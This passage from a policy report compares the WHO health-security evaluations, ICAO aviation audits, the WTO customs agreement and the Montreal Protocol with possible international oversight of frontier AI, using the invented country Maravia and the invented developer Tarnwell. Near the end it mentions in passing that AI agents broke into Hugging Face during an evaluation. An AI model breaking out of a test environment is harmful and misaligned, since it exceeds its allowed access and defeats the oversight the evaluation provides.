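A country that scores 2 for hazards and 8 for vulnerability gets a combined score of √(2 × 8) = 4, while an ordinary average would give it 5, so one severe problem counts for more. Countries with low combined and capacity scores form the group with the highest risk and need. The capacity score draws on the self-reports, external evaluations and other data, such as those on doctors, electricity and animal health. The Fund acknowledges that there is no gold standard to check the result against and that missing data can make a country look worse than it is.

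Being on the list does not guarantee a grant. The Pandemic Fund's *Guidance Note For Applicants of the Fourth Call to Proposals* (2026) says each government privately learns the maximum it can receive and has until 31 March 2027 to apply. The government must work with an approved organisation, such as the World Bank or UNICEF, which passes on the money and supervises the project. Under the fund's *Scoring and Weighting Methodology* (2026), reviewers ask what assessments from the past four years found and whether the project fits the national action plan. An application must score at least 80 percent overall and in each of five sections.

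With the fixed maximum, weak governments do not have to compete against countries that need less help but may write better proposals. The Fund does not pay for preparing applications, though, so a ministry with few capable staff still has to rely on its partner organisation to complete them.

Another problem is that the Pandemic Fund's *Results Framework with Indicator Reference Sheets* (2023) measures success by improved or sustained scores on the same assessments. A government that wants a grant gains from a low score beforehand and a high one afterwards, and it writes the self-report both times. An official could raise a score from 2 to 3 without training anybody. The selection method uses many other data, which makes it harder to win a grant by understating the first score. Outside evaluators could catch an inflated second score, but a grant lasts three years and evaluations come every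 four or five. For the same reason, the claim in the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) that 71 percent of projects report better detection and analysis of disease deserves some caution.

In 2026 an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa competed with this long-term work. The virus that caused it had no vaccine or treatment, and by November it had killed nearly 5,000 people, mostly in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to WHO's director-general. The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) made up to $220.6 million available, of which $175.7 million was to come from projects already under way in nine countries. Those projects let the Fund move money quickly, but using the money for the response leaves less for the preparations it was meant to buy, unless somebody replaces it.

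Amendments to the Regulations that governments adopted in 2024 also create a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to analyse unmet needs, help states find and apply for money, and encourage funders to work together. The mechanism depends on voluntary contributions, so a state with a documented gap still has no right to a grant. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is not yet in force because governments are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

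### What an AI evaluation could copy

Maravia, the invented country that scored a B for safety research, could go through much the same procedure. Its officials would score themselves, outsiders would check the scores, and the government would attach prices to what was missing. The levels would have to describe what people can do. For judging dangerous-capability evaluations they might look like this:

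| Level | What Maravia's regulator can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has the job of judging evaluations |
| 2 | Named staff can explain what a developer tested |
| 3 | Staff can repeat a published evaluation and get the same result |
| 4 | Staff can find a flaw that outsiders have planted in an evaluation |
| 5 | Staff can design an evaluation for a new model and train another country's regulator |

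Suppose the officials give themselves a 4. The visitors show them a flawed evaluation, in which the testers never tried to get the model to stop refusing. The officials miss the flaw, so their score drops to 3. The plan then calls for two experienced evaluators at $150,000 a year each and $100,000 a year for computing, a total of $1.2 million over three years. It also specifies that parliament must give the regulator access to unreleased models.

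States' agreement on a shared set of duties would be harder to copy. They had accepted the same Regulations before WHO scored them, but Maravia may have no law on frontier AI. Evaluators could score it against whatever duties it has taken on, but could not then compare it fairly with its neighbours. WHO can also borrow epidemiologists from health ministries around the world, while few governments have frontier AI evaluators to lend.

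Although a published report of weak health laboratories may attract donors to a country, publishing the fact that a developer guards its model weights badly may attract thieves. Evaluators could publish the scores and priorities and give the security details only to the government and whoever has agreed to help.

A costed plan also needs a funder. WHO's evaluations ran for more than six years before the Pandemic Fund existed, so similar evaluations for AI could start without a fund, but early participants might wait for funding as long as Nigeria has.

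The slow pace of change in health is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. A competent disease laboratory will still be useful in five years, but even in health, WHO's revisions made scores from different years hard to compare. An AI regulator that could find the planted flaw in March might miss the equivalent flaw in a much more capable model by December. Evaluators could check legal powers, budgets and staffing every four years or so, as WHO does, but they would have to repeat the practical test whenever a new generation of models made the previous version too easy.

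## Aviation: audits that can close markets

In aviation, a bad audit finding can close foreign routes to a country's airlines, so governments have a commercial reason to fix what auditors find, and to accept help if they can't fix it alone. A low score on a WHO evaluation, by contrast, has few consequences for a country and may even help it qualify for a grant.

### What the auditors examine

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for international flights. Since 1999 it has also audited how well governments enforce them. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 states. The six it had never audited include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, which probably need help more than most.

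The auditors examine not the airlines but the authority that certifies airlines, licenses pilots and inspects both. A country can therefore do badly even if its main airline flies safely without much supervision.

ICAO divides a government's safety oversight work into eight "critical elements". The table shows average scores for 159 states from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers the period up to the end of 2024.

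| Critical element | What a state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Technical personnel | Qualified inspectors who receive regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
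| Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold a licence | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving problems | Action, including penalties, until somebody fixes the problem | 55.1% | 57.1% |

ICAO calls the score "effective implementation". It is the percentage of applicable questions on which the state satisfies the auditors:

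effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

The edition that ICAO used for these audits had 790 questions. If 90 of them do not apply to a country because it builds no aircraft, and the auditors are satisfied on 490 of the other 700, the country scores 70 percent.

The first five elements cover what a government sets up, and the last three cover how it uses what it has set up. Scores for the first five rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years, while scores for the last three rose by only 3.7. By 2024, West and Central Africa had almost caught up with Europe on legislation (83 percent to Europe's 85), but scored 36 percent on resolving problems, compared with Europe's 70.

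Each applicable question has the same weight in the overall score, so a missing training record can lower it as much as a failure to stop an unsafe airline. ICAO deals with this partly by calculating a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. It can also issue a stronger warning, a "significant safety concern", even to a country with a respectable score. It does this when a government lets the holder of a licence or certificate use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights.

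ICAO gives every member state the technical details of a concern, so that each can decide whether to act, and publishes concerns that remain unresolved. To get a concern removed, the government has to show that it has fixed the problem. Auditors can check a new law from their desks, but they usually have to visit to see whether inspectors are doing their jobs.

### Who closes the market, and who helps

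ICAO cannot ground an airline. Governments decide which foreign airlines may enter their airspace, and they use ICAO's standards to justify the decision.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of other countries' aviation authorities. A country that meets ICAO's standards gets Category 1, and one that does not gets Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start or expand services to the United States. Some other governments, such as South Korea's, follow the American rating (The Pattaya News, *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA*, 2025).

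The EU publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. In June 2026 the list included 154 banned airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considered inadequate, 22 were Russian, and only six were banned for their own safety failings. A safe airline can therefore lose its European routes because its government supervises airlines badly. In a survey cited in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline.

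States get help from ICAO's No Country Left Behind programme and from other governments. They can also hand some of the work to a regional body, which spreads the cost of specialists. They remain legally responsible, though, and need enough staff to act on what the regional body tells them.

After a 2016 audit, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI*). Kyrgyzstan resolved its significant safety concern, but the EU, which had banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, did not lift the ban until June 2026. Shortly before that, the Kyrgyz authority suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven (ch-aviation, 2026).

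The European Commission argues that countries tend to improve their oversight under scrutiny because they want to keep their airlines off the list. Kyrgyzstan suspended five of its own airlines, which supports this argument, since few governments would do that without a strong reason. However, the ban had already lasted ten years when the 2016 audit found a serious problem, so market pressure alone had not produced a competent authority.

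### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

Thailand had held the FAA's Category 1 safety rating since 1997, according to CAPA's *Thailand regains Category 1 safety rating from US FAA* (2025). In June 2015 ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand's certification of airlines, and that December the FAA lowered the country's rating to Category 2. Shepardson's *US reinstates Thailand’s top aviation safety rating* (2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying airlines to carry hazardous goods.

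The Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). The consulting arm of Britain's aviation authority helped CAAT re-examine the country's airlines against ICAO's standards. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017.

Regaining the American rating took more than seven years longer. The FAA began a full reassessment in November 2024 and identified 36 problems, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). Some press reports link the 36 problems to the 2015 downgrade, but CAAT is more likely to have the date right because it had to fix them. CAAT improved its technical and safety regulations under a corrective action plan and held final talks with the FAA from 10 to 12 March 2025, according to the Thai Public Relations Department's *Thailand’s Aviation Safety Standard Status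 Has Been Upgraded*. The upgrade followed on 22 April.

Once CAAT had a list of 36 specific problems, it satisfied the FAA in about five months. It had already spent years building up its staff and procedures, so a new regulator could not expect to work as fast. But a list of specific problems is easier to act on than a low rating.

The harm done by the downgrade is hard to measure. For almost ten years, Thai airlines could not start flights to the United States or sell seats on new routes through US partners. Yet when the rating was restored, no airline from either country was flying between the two, according to ch-aviation (2025). The downgrade had not barred US airlines from flying to Thailand. United Airlines had left more than a year before it, and CAAT (2025) welcomed the airline back in October 2025. Weak demand may therefore have kept Thai airlines off some routes even with a better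 rating.

This may also explain why Thailand dealt with ICAO's concern so much sooner. Closing a market to a country gives it a strong incentive only if it wants to sell there, and the American rating mainly affected routes that Thai airlines were not flying. Any member state could act on ICAO's concern, including Thailand's neighbours.

### Whether better audits mean fewer crashes

Aviation has become much safer since the audits began. ICAO applied the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to later traffic and compared the resulting estimate with the actual number of accidents. Fatal accidents fell even though traffic grew. Over a longer period, Trager and colleagues report a fall from 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers.

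Neither comparison isolates the effect of the audits. Aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training all improved over the same years, and ICAO acknowledges that technology and other measures contributed. A better test would compare countries with high and low audit scores, after allowing for traffic, income and the age of their aircraft.

Such a test needs many countries because fatal accidents are rare. A country with 50,000 flights a year and a rate of two fatal accidents per million flights can expect one every ten years. Five years without one after a poor audit result would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the auditors were right.

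Among countries that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. The overall gain of about five points may be a sign that the programme works, as ICAO believes, but 44 percent of the repeat audits ended with a lower score. A pass should expire, because a country that loses its best inspectors to an airline can lose much of its capacity in a few years.

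Like the health evaluations, the audits are therefore better evidence of what a government can do than of how many deaths it will prevent.

### A proposal to certify countries for AI

Trager and colleagues want to use the aviation model for civilian AI. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, while each country's own regulator supervised its developers. The scheme would work as follows:

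1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also refuse to sell uncertified countries advanced chips, models and other things needed to build AI.

The standards might require licences for developers, for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. At the prices assumed earlier for Tarnwell, the invented company in Lisbon, a training run of this size costs about $1.4 million. Many companies can afford that, so many countries would have developers to license unless the IAIO raised the compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues expected to change over time.

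Trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, so each government would rather leave the punishment to others. The proposal addresses this by letting the IAIO refuse to certify any country that has not written the trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law. However, if one very large market left the scheme, others might follow.

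One reason to expect this to work is the review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties on trade and finance did better than most. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

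### Who would hold the power over markets

The United States can put pressure on Thailand because Thai airlines need US permission to land at American airports, and Thailand has no comparable power in return. An AI scheme would be at least as uneven, because the largest markets, the leading developers and much of the chip industry are in a few countries.

If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, other countries would have to stop importing products built on American models, which many of their own companies use every day. They would probably find a reason to keep importing them. A refusal to certify Maravia, the invented country from earlier sections, would be easier to enforce, because other countries would lose almost nothing by blocking its few AI exports. The scheme would therefore put the least pressure on the countries that build most frontier models.

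Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful countries have conflicting interests. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and perhaps starting with a small group of willing governments. A reserved seat may persuade a powerful country to join, but it also gives that country more influence over whether it passes its own audit.

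The restrictions would also be harder to enforce than in aviation. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can find it, but a model can run on a server in another country, and anyone can copy its weights once they are public. Products that "embody" AI would be even harder to identify. If engineers in Maravia used an uncertified model to design a pump, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the pump. Trager and colleagues admit that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further.

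The EU can already act more directly by ordering a company, wherever it is based, to withdraw a model from the European market. It can do this without judging whether the US or China supervises its developers well. This is practical while there are only a few frontier developers. If cheaper training eventually leads to hundreds, the EU will have more reason to rely on other countries' regulators, as it does with airlines, and certification will become more useful.

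### What the auditors would check

Most of ICAO's eight elements have an obvious equivalent in AI. Auditors could ask whether Maravia's law lets its regulator examine an unreleased model, whether the regulator has staff who can recognise a weak biological test, and whether it has ever made a developer fix a problem.

Answers in an AI audit would be harder to judge than those in an aviation audit. ICAO's auditors base their questions on detailed standards that governments have agreed on over decades. AI evaluators still disagree about how to test for some dangerous capabilities, and their methods soon go out of date. Trager and colleagues make certification depend on a consensus about minimum standards, so the IAIO might have to start with duties that are easier to check, such as licensing large data centres and reporting incidents.

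ICAO's scoring formula would also give misleading results for many countries. If Maravia has no frontier developer, questions about inspecting one do not apply. Maravia might satisfy the auditors on 32 of the remaining 40 questions and score 80 percent without its regulator having examined a model. If Tarnwell then moved there, the score would not show whether Maravia could supervise the company. To find out, auditors would need to test the regulator's staff on a practice case.

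Secrecy would also make regulators harder to assess. Trager and colleagues leave the supervision of leading developers to their home governments, partly so that IAIO staff cannot learn trade secrets and pass them to rivals. The IAIO would then have to judge the American regulator largely from what that regulator chose to disclose. Trager and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and private briefings for a few trusted officials, but accept that some governments will still withhold information.

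### Whether poor countries would be shut out

A country that fails an aviation audit loses routes, while one that failed an IAIO audit might lose access to chips and advanced models. Its hospitals and universities could need these even if it had no AI industry. Losing access could also make it harder for the country to train the people it needed to pass a later audit.

Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies on behalf of any government that asks. Its staff would do the technical work, and the government would impose the penalties. The IAIO would also lend experts and help governments set up their own regulators. This would cost a small country much less than building a full testing agency and would let several countries share scarce specialists.

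The proposal is a good answer to a shortage of staff, but Maravia's parliament would still have to pass the law, and somebody in its government would have to understand the IAIO's findings well enough to act on them. ICAO gives the same warning to states that rely on regional bodies. The proposal also does not settle who would pay, and Maravia might not be able to afford the service if it had to buy it.

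The IAIO would also have a conflict of interest. If its staff monitored Maravia's developers badly, its certifiers would have to fail Maravia because of their own colleagues' work. Trager and colleagues put monitoring and certification in separate parts of the organisation, which helps, but both parts would answer to the same board. Separate organisations would be safer, for the same reason that a developer's adviser should not also audit it.

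The order of events matters at least as much. If the restrictions applied on the day of a failed audit, Maravia would be under them while it waited for experts to arrive. That wait can be long, as it was for Thailand and Kyrgyzstan. The IAIO could instead offer monitoring first and apply restrictions only if Maravia refused the offer or ignored the results. Countries would then have a strong reason to accept help, and those that accepted it would keep their access while they learned.

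### What has happened to the proposal since 2023

Trager and colleagues hoped governments would start the process at a global summit and agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Governments have since held AI summits in countries including Britain, South Korea and France, but as of late 2026 no international body certifies countries' oversight of AI.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) places the IAIO among many competing proposals. Some researchers want a treaty that limits training compute, or a single international laboratory for the most powerful models. Others think rivalry between governments makes any new treaty or institution unrealistic for now, and would rather strengthen existing bodies.

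Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty that would let a network of AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) pause development of a dangerous model. They also report a proposal for regional institutes to serve countries that lack the expertise for audits. A regional institute could do much of the work intended for the IAIO's monitoring service, and neighbouring governments could set one up without first agreeing to restrict trade.

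## Trade and ozone: obligations that wait for assistance

Under the proposed certification scheme for AI, Maravia could lose access to chips while still waiting for help to pass its audit. Two treaties avoid this problem by delaying a duty until a country can meet it. The Trade Facilitation Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is meant to get goods through customs faster. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only the Protocol has a fund that richer members must pay into.

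### Sorting duties into A, B and C

The customs agreement took effect in February 2017, and rich countries had to carry out all of it at once. According to the text in the WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, a developing country puts each measure into one of three categories:

- **Category A:** the country carries out the measure immediately, or within a year if it belongs to the least-developed countries, the UN's group of the poorest states.
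- **Category B:** the country carries it out later, on a date it chooses.
- **Category C:** the country carries it out later, after outside help has given it the capacity.

Nobody checks how a country sorts its measures, so it can put an easy one in category C in the hope of getting money for it. It can also move a measure from B to C if the work turns out harder than expected. Under Article 13, a country does not have to carry out a measure until it has the capacity to do so. The rest of the procedure is meant to keep this exemption from lasting forever.

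Suppose Maravia puts the "single window" in category C. This is an electronic system through which traders send all the documents for a shipment once, instead of separately to customs, health inspectors and other agencies. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Maravia tells a committee of WTO members which measure it has put in category C, gives a rough date and describes the help it needs.
2. Within a year, Maravia and its donors report what help they have arranged.
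3. Within another 18 months, they report on progress and Maravia sets a definite date, say 31 December 2026.
4. If Maravia is going to be late, it has to give a new date and its reasons at least 120 days in advance, so by 2 September. It automatically gets a first extension of up to 18 months, which takes it to the end of June 2028.
5. For a longer extension, or a second one, Maravia needs the committee's approval. Members have to consider the request sympathetically and can take account of its trouble in finding a donor.
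6. If the committee refuses and Maravia believes it still lacks the capacity, it can say so formally. The committee then has 60 days to set up a group of five independent experts, who examine Maravia's claim and make a recommendation within 120 days.

A country that neither sets a date for a measure nor asks for more time must carry out the measure within a year of the deadline for setting the date. Least-developed countries get about five and a half years to settle their category C dates, and their first automatic extension can last up to three years.

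The five experts must know about customs reform and capacity-building, and come from both developed and developing countries. If the members can't agree on the five within 20 days, the head of the WTO chooses them. While the experts work, no other member can bring a legal dispute against Maravia over the single window. That protection ends when the committee first meets after receiving the experts' recommendation, though for a least-developed country it can last up to two years longer.

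The expert group is the agreement's only independent check on whether a country really lacks capacity, and it comes at the end of a process that can take years. By then Maravia might have spent a long time looking for a software donor when its real problem was that the health ministry refused to share data with customs. Experts could have discovered this in the first year.

The least-developed countries also get a grace period. For eight years after one of them carries out a category B or C measure, other members cannot bring a dispute about it, which gives officials time to fix a new system that works badly at first. Maravia, as an ordinary developing country, gets no such period for its category B and C measures.

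### Many needs still have no donor

Nine years after the agreement took effect, nobody knows whether most category C measures have a donor. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) counted 1,144 such measures in 97 countries on 10 June.

| What countries have reported | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A donor has agreed to help | 298 | 26% |
| No donor | 153 | 13% |
| The country did the work with its own resources | 33 | 3% |
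| Unknown | 660 | 58% |

The unknown share is so large partly because countries report little about donors and what they report may be out of date, as the WTO acknowledged in *WTO members focus on TFA implementation, transit issues and capacity-building* (EIN Presswire). For Tunisia, the WTO's *Technical assistance projects* lists one measure with a donor and 17 whose status is unknown.

The Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility (TFAF), a WTO office that helps countries find donors, tried to fill this gap by asking the countries themselves. TFAF's *Mobilization of Assistance and Capacity Building* (2025) reports that 54 of the 97 countries answered, and that they were still looking for help with 354 of their 688 category C measures. Seventeen countries, including Tunisia, had no active donor, so "unknown" probably often means "none". Few countries from the Caribbean or Europe answered, though,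 so those that did may not be typical.

About 69 percent of the countries had at least one donor or agency helping them with the agreement, but only six of the 54 had stopped looking for more help. TFAF concluded that getting help that fits the need is harder than finding a donor or agency to work with. Donors like to offer things they have built before, such as a website that lists a country's import rules, and governments often struggle to keep these up to date after the project ends. Few donors want to stay for the several rounds of work needed to improve cooperation between border agencies.

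Some governments also requested laboratories and computer systems that they did not necessarily need in order to comply with the rules on testing imported goods. This is a predictable weakness of letting countries describe their own gaps, because they may misunderstand the rule or see a chance to get extra assistance.

TFAF can give small grants to countries that find no other donor. In 2025 its selection committee considered 13 applications for grants to carry out projects and approved seven. But TFAF (2026) reported that it had received no new contributions for four years and could no longer fund grants. In June 2026 several delegations called for more money. The donors replied that the question of how effective assistance is went beyond the facility, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. That may be true, but Maravia still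 needs someone to pay for its software. The donors are within their rights, because under the agreement they promise only to "facilitate" help on terms they accept.

By June 2026, 52 countries had asked for extensions on 386 measures, most often for the single window. The committee had approved only 28 of the 94 requests that came in late. Countries have also finished 79 category C measures ahead of schedule. This is some evidence that they do not use the category merely to stall, although a few may have initially asked for more time than they needed.

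The WTO's *Explore the status of donor arrangements and technical assistance* gives the overall rate of implementation commitments as 89.7 percent. The figure is based on governments' notifications to the WTO, not on inspections of their customs posts.

### Ozone: later deadlines and a fund

The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries extra time without asking each one to describe its weaknesses. A developing country qualified for the extra time if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Rich countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and foam, by 1996, except for a few essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and stop by 2010.

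If Maravia had been a member, it could not have gained five more years by calling its environment ministry weak. The intermediate cuts would also have shown, long before 2010, whether it was on course, whereas the customs agreement has only one date for each measure.

Governments agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol compared with carrying on as before. The Protocol recognises that their ability to comply depends on this money and on access to new technology. Three UN agencies and the World Bank help governments prepare and carry out the projects the Fund pays for.

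Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the Fund's executive committee. If they can't reach a consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. This stops donors from imposing their terms on recipients and recipients from voting themselves more money. A country that doubts a helper's motives has more reason to trust this arrangement than an office run by donors alone.

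Donors have contributed more than $4 billion to the Fund since 1991, and governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Protocol. In 2022 the Protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world, and by around 2066 over Antarctica. It also helped that chemical companies had developed substitutes and that only a few companies made the original chemicals. But poor countries would have had much less reason to convert their factories on time without money from the Fund to pay for it.

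### What one factory's conversion costs

The Fund pays for individual factories as well as government offices. Suppose a company in Maravia uses 50,000 kg of CFC a year to make insulating foam for refrigerators and wants to switch to a flammable substitute. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the Fund's approach.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New foaming machine | $400,000 |
| Ventilation and gas detectors | $120,000 |
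| Training and trial runs | $40,000 |
| Less: a repair the old machine needed anyway | −$60,000 |
| **Extra capital cost** | **$500,000** |
| Extra cost of materials, $50,000 a year for two years | $100,000 |
| **Total incremental cost** | **$600,000** |

A company from a rich country owns a quarter of the factory, and the Fund does not pay that owner's share. This leaves

$600,000 × 0.75 = $450,000

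or $9 for each kilogram of CFC that the factory stops using every year. The Fund's committee has set ceilings on the cost per kilogram for many kinds of factory. If the ceiling here is $8, the grant is 50,000 × $8 = $400,000, and the company and its owners have to find the other $200,000.

The subtraction for the repair matters because the company would have spent that money anyway. Without the subtraction, factories could get new machines for free by citing ozone protection. The committee also set cut-off dates and refused to pay to convert production lines installed after those dates. Otherwise a company could have built a line that used CFCs just to be paid to convert it.

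### When a country misses a target

Every year governments report how much of each chemical they make, import and export. A committee of ten governments examines cases in which a country seems to have missed a target. Another member, the Protocol's secretariat or the country itself can raise the problem. The committee usually works with the country on a plan with dates, then makes a recommendation to the meeting of all the members. The meeting can arrange help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the Protocol, such as trading in the chemicals or receiving money from the Fund.

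Under the Protocol, a developing country can also announce that it has done everything practicable but cannot comply because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived. The members must then decide how to respond, and nobody can use the non-compliance procedure against the country until they meet. The customs agreement's expert group offers similar protection, but a claim under the Protocol is partly a complaint about the donors.

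Russia and several of its neighbours warned in 1995 that they would miss the 1996 deadline. Russia did not count as a developing country, so it could not use the Multilateral Fund. The members instead supported aid from the Global Environment Facility, and they restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. It got help and pressure together, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

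The Protocol's main weakness is that it relies on yearly figures from governments. In 2018 scientists who measure the atmosphere reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although all production should have ended in 2010. Nobody would have noticed the rise so soon from the official reports alone. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities increased inspections.

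### How the two designs differ

| | Customs agreement | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the gap? | Each country, one measure at a time | Nobody has to, because eligible developing countries share a later timetable |
| Who checks it? | Usually nobody before the expert group | Fund officials check the cost of each project, and a committee checks yearly figures |
| Who pays? | Donors, if they choose to | Richer members, through the Fund |
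| What limits delay? | A definite date, the committee's approval for repeated extensions, and the risk of a dispute | Fixed cuts, payments that depend on results, cautions and suspension |

The Protocol is the better design where governments agree on what to do and can measure it. Its officials could measure CFCs in kilograms and ask suppliers the price of a new machine. Much of AI safety has no comparable unit of measurement. If Maravia hires two evaluators, nobody can say how much that reduces the risk, so a cost ceiling would be largely arbitrary.

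Incremental cost can still be calculated for regulators. The invented plan from the health section would give Maravia two experienced evaluators and computing for $1.2 million over three years. Suppose the government had already budgeted for two ordinary inspectors at $40,000 a year each. Hiring the evaluators instead would save it $240,000 over the three years, so a fund would owe it the remaining $960,000. A fund like the one proposed at the UN for AI could pay this, but only if governments give it the money.

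The customs agreement is more useful for deciding which duties should wait, because countries differ in what they can do. Maravia might be able to pass a law on its own but need help to judge a biological test, while a neighbour might have the scientists but no law. Sorting each duty separately would show these differences. But an expert needs to check the sorting in the first year, and a donor should commit before anyone sets the date.

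### Which AI duties could wait

No AI treaty has categories like these, but one can sort the main duties in a similar way.

| Duty | Who owes it | Suggested category | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a regulator and give it legal powers | State | B | The government follows another regulator's warnings |
| Collect and study incident reports | State | B or C | Developers keep records and hand them over later |
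| Judge developers' dangerous-capability evaluations | State | C | A regulator elsewhere judges them |
| Publish a safety framework | Developer | A | Free templates already exist |
| Report incidents it knows about | Developer | A, where a regulator can receive them | Nothing has to wait |
| Test a model for dangerous capabilities | Developer | C, but only if the model waits too | No release |
| Put safeguards on a dangerous model | Developer | Cannot wait | No release |
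| Protect the model's weights | Developer | Cannot wait | No training of models worth stealing |

A delay in incident reporting is tolerable in most countries. If Maravia starts collecting reports in 2029 instead of 2027, it will learn some lessons late, and a failure it could have warned others about may happen twice. But if developers keep good records, officials can read them later. The delay resembles the late opening of a single window for trade documents, which costs traders money every day but does no harm that the government can't fix.

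Some delay was also tolerable in protecting the ozone layer, because each extra tonne of CFC did only a little more damage and the countries given more time to comply had started from a low level of use. But a single release of a dangerous model's weights may be enough to cause serious harm, and nobody can recall the copies.

The risk also grows with the number of exemptions. Suppose that releasing a poorly tested model has a 1 percent chance of leading to irreversible harm. That may sound acceptable for one struggling company. If twenty companies get the same exemption and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is

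1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

or about 18 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but an exemption that looks harmless for each company can be a bad policy for all of them.

Who owes the duty also matters. If no frontier developer is based in Maravia, its regulator can take several years to learn how to judge evaluations, because foreign regulators are examining the same models. That would no longer be acceptable if Tarnwell moved there from Lisbon, which it might do because Maravia's duties had not started yet. The Multilateral Fund's cut-off dates suggest giving extra time only for what already exists. Maravia could keep its later date for supervising the companies it already has, but a developer that arrived after the cut-off would need approval from a regulator that could already judge evaluations.

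### Holding a model back until help arrives

The best way to guard against delay is to split the duty in two. A developer that cannot test its model may wait for help, but it may not release the model until the testing is done. The ban on release gives the developer a reason to look for a biologist who can help with the testing, which simply extending the deadline would not.

Waiting is expensive, though. Tarnwell spent about $14 million on its final training run. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, then after six months a rival could train an equally good model for

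$14 million × 10^(−0.25) ≈ $7.9 million

Tarnwell would lose much of its lead because it could not find a biologist, while a richer developer with three biologists could release its model at once. The richer developer might also be slow to lend Tarnwell one of them.

One possible answer is to give the helper a deadline. If Tarnwell asks for an evaluator and no public body supplies one within, say, 60 days, Tarnwell could begin the staged release described earlier, with a few hundred identified customers and the riskiest biological topics blocked. It still should not be allowed to release the weights. The staged release would bring in some money, although it would not prove that the model was safe.

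Public money should not cover Tarnwell's lost sales, though, because a company could then train a model it had no means of testing and rely on the compensation for income.

Holding back the release does not deal with every danger. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. The developer should therefore have security in place before the training run produces a model worth stealing, and an isolated test environment before it lets the model act on its own. If Tarnwell needs outside help with either, it should ask before it spends $14 million on the run, when waiting costs it much less.

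## Weapons controls and cybersecurity: matching requests with providers

If Maravia delays a duty until help arrives, someone still has to provide that help. The ozone treaty has a fund for this, but in many other fields an international body can only introduce a country to governments and organisations that might pay.

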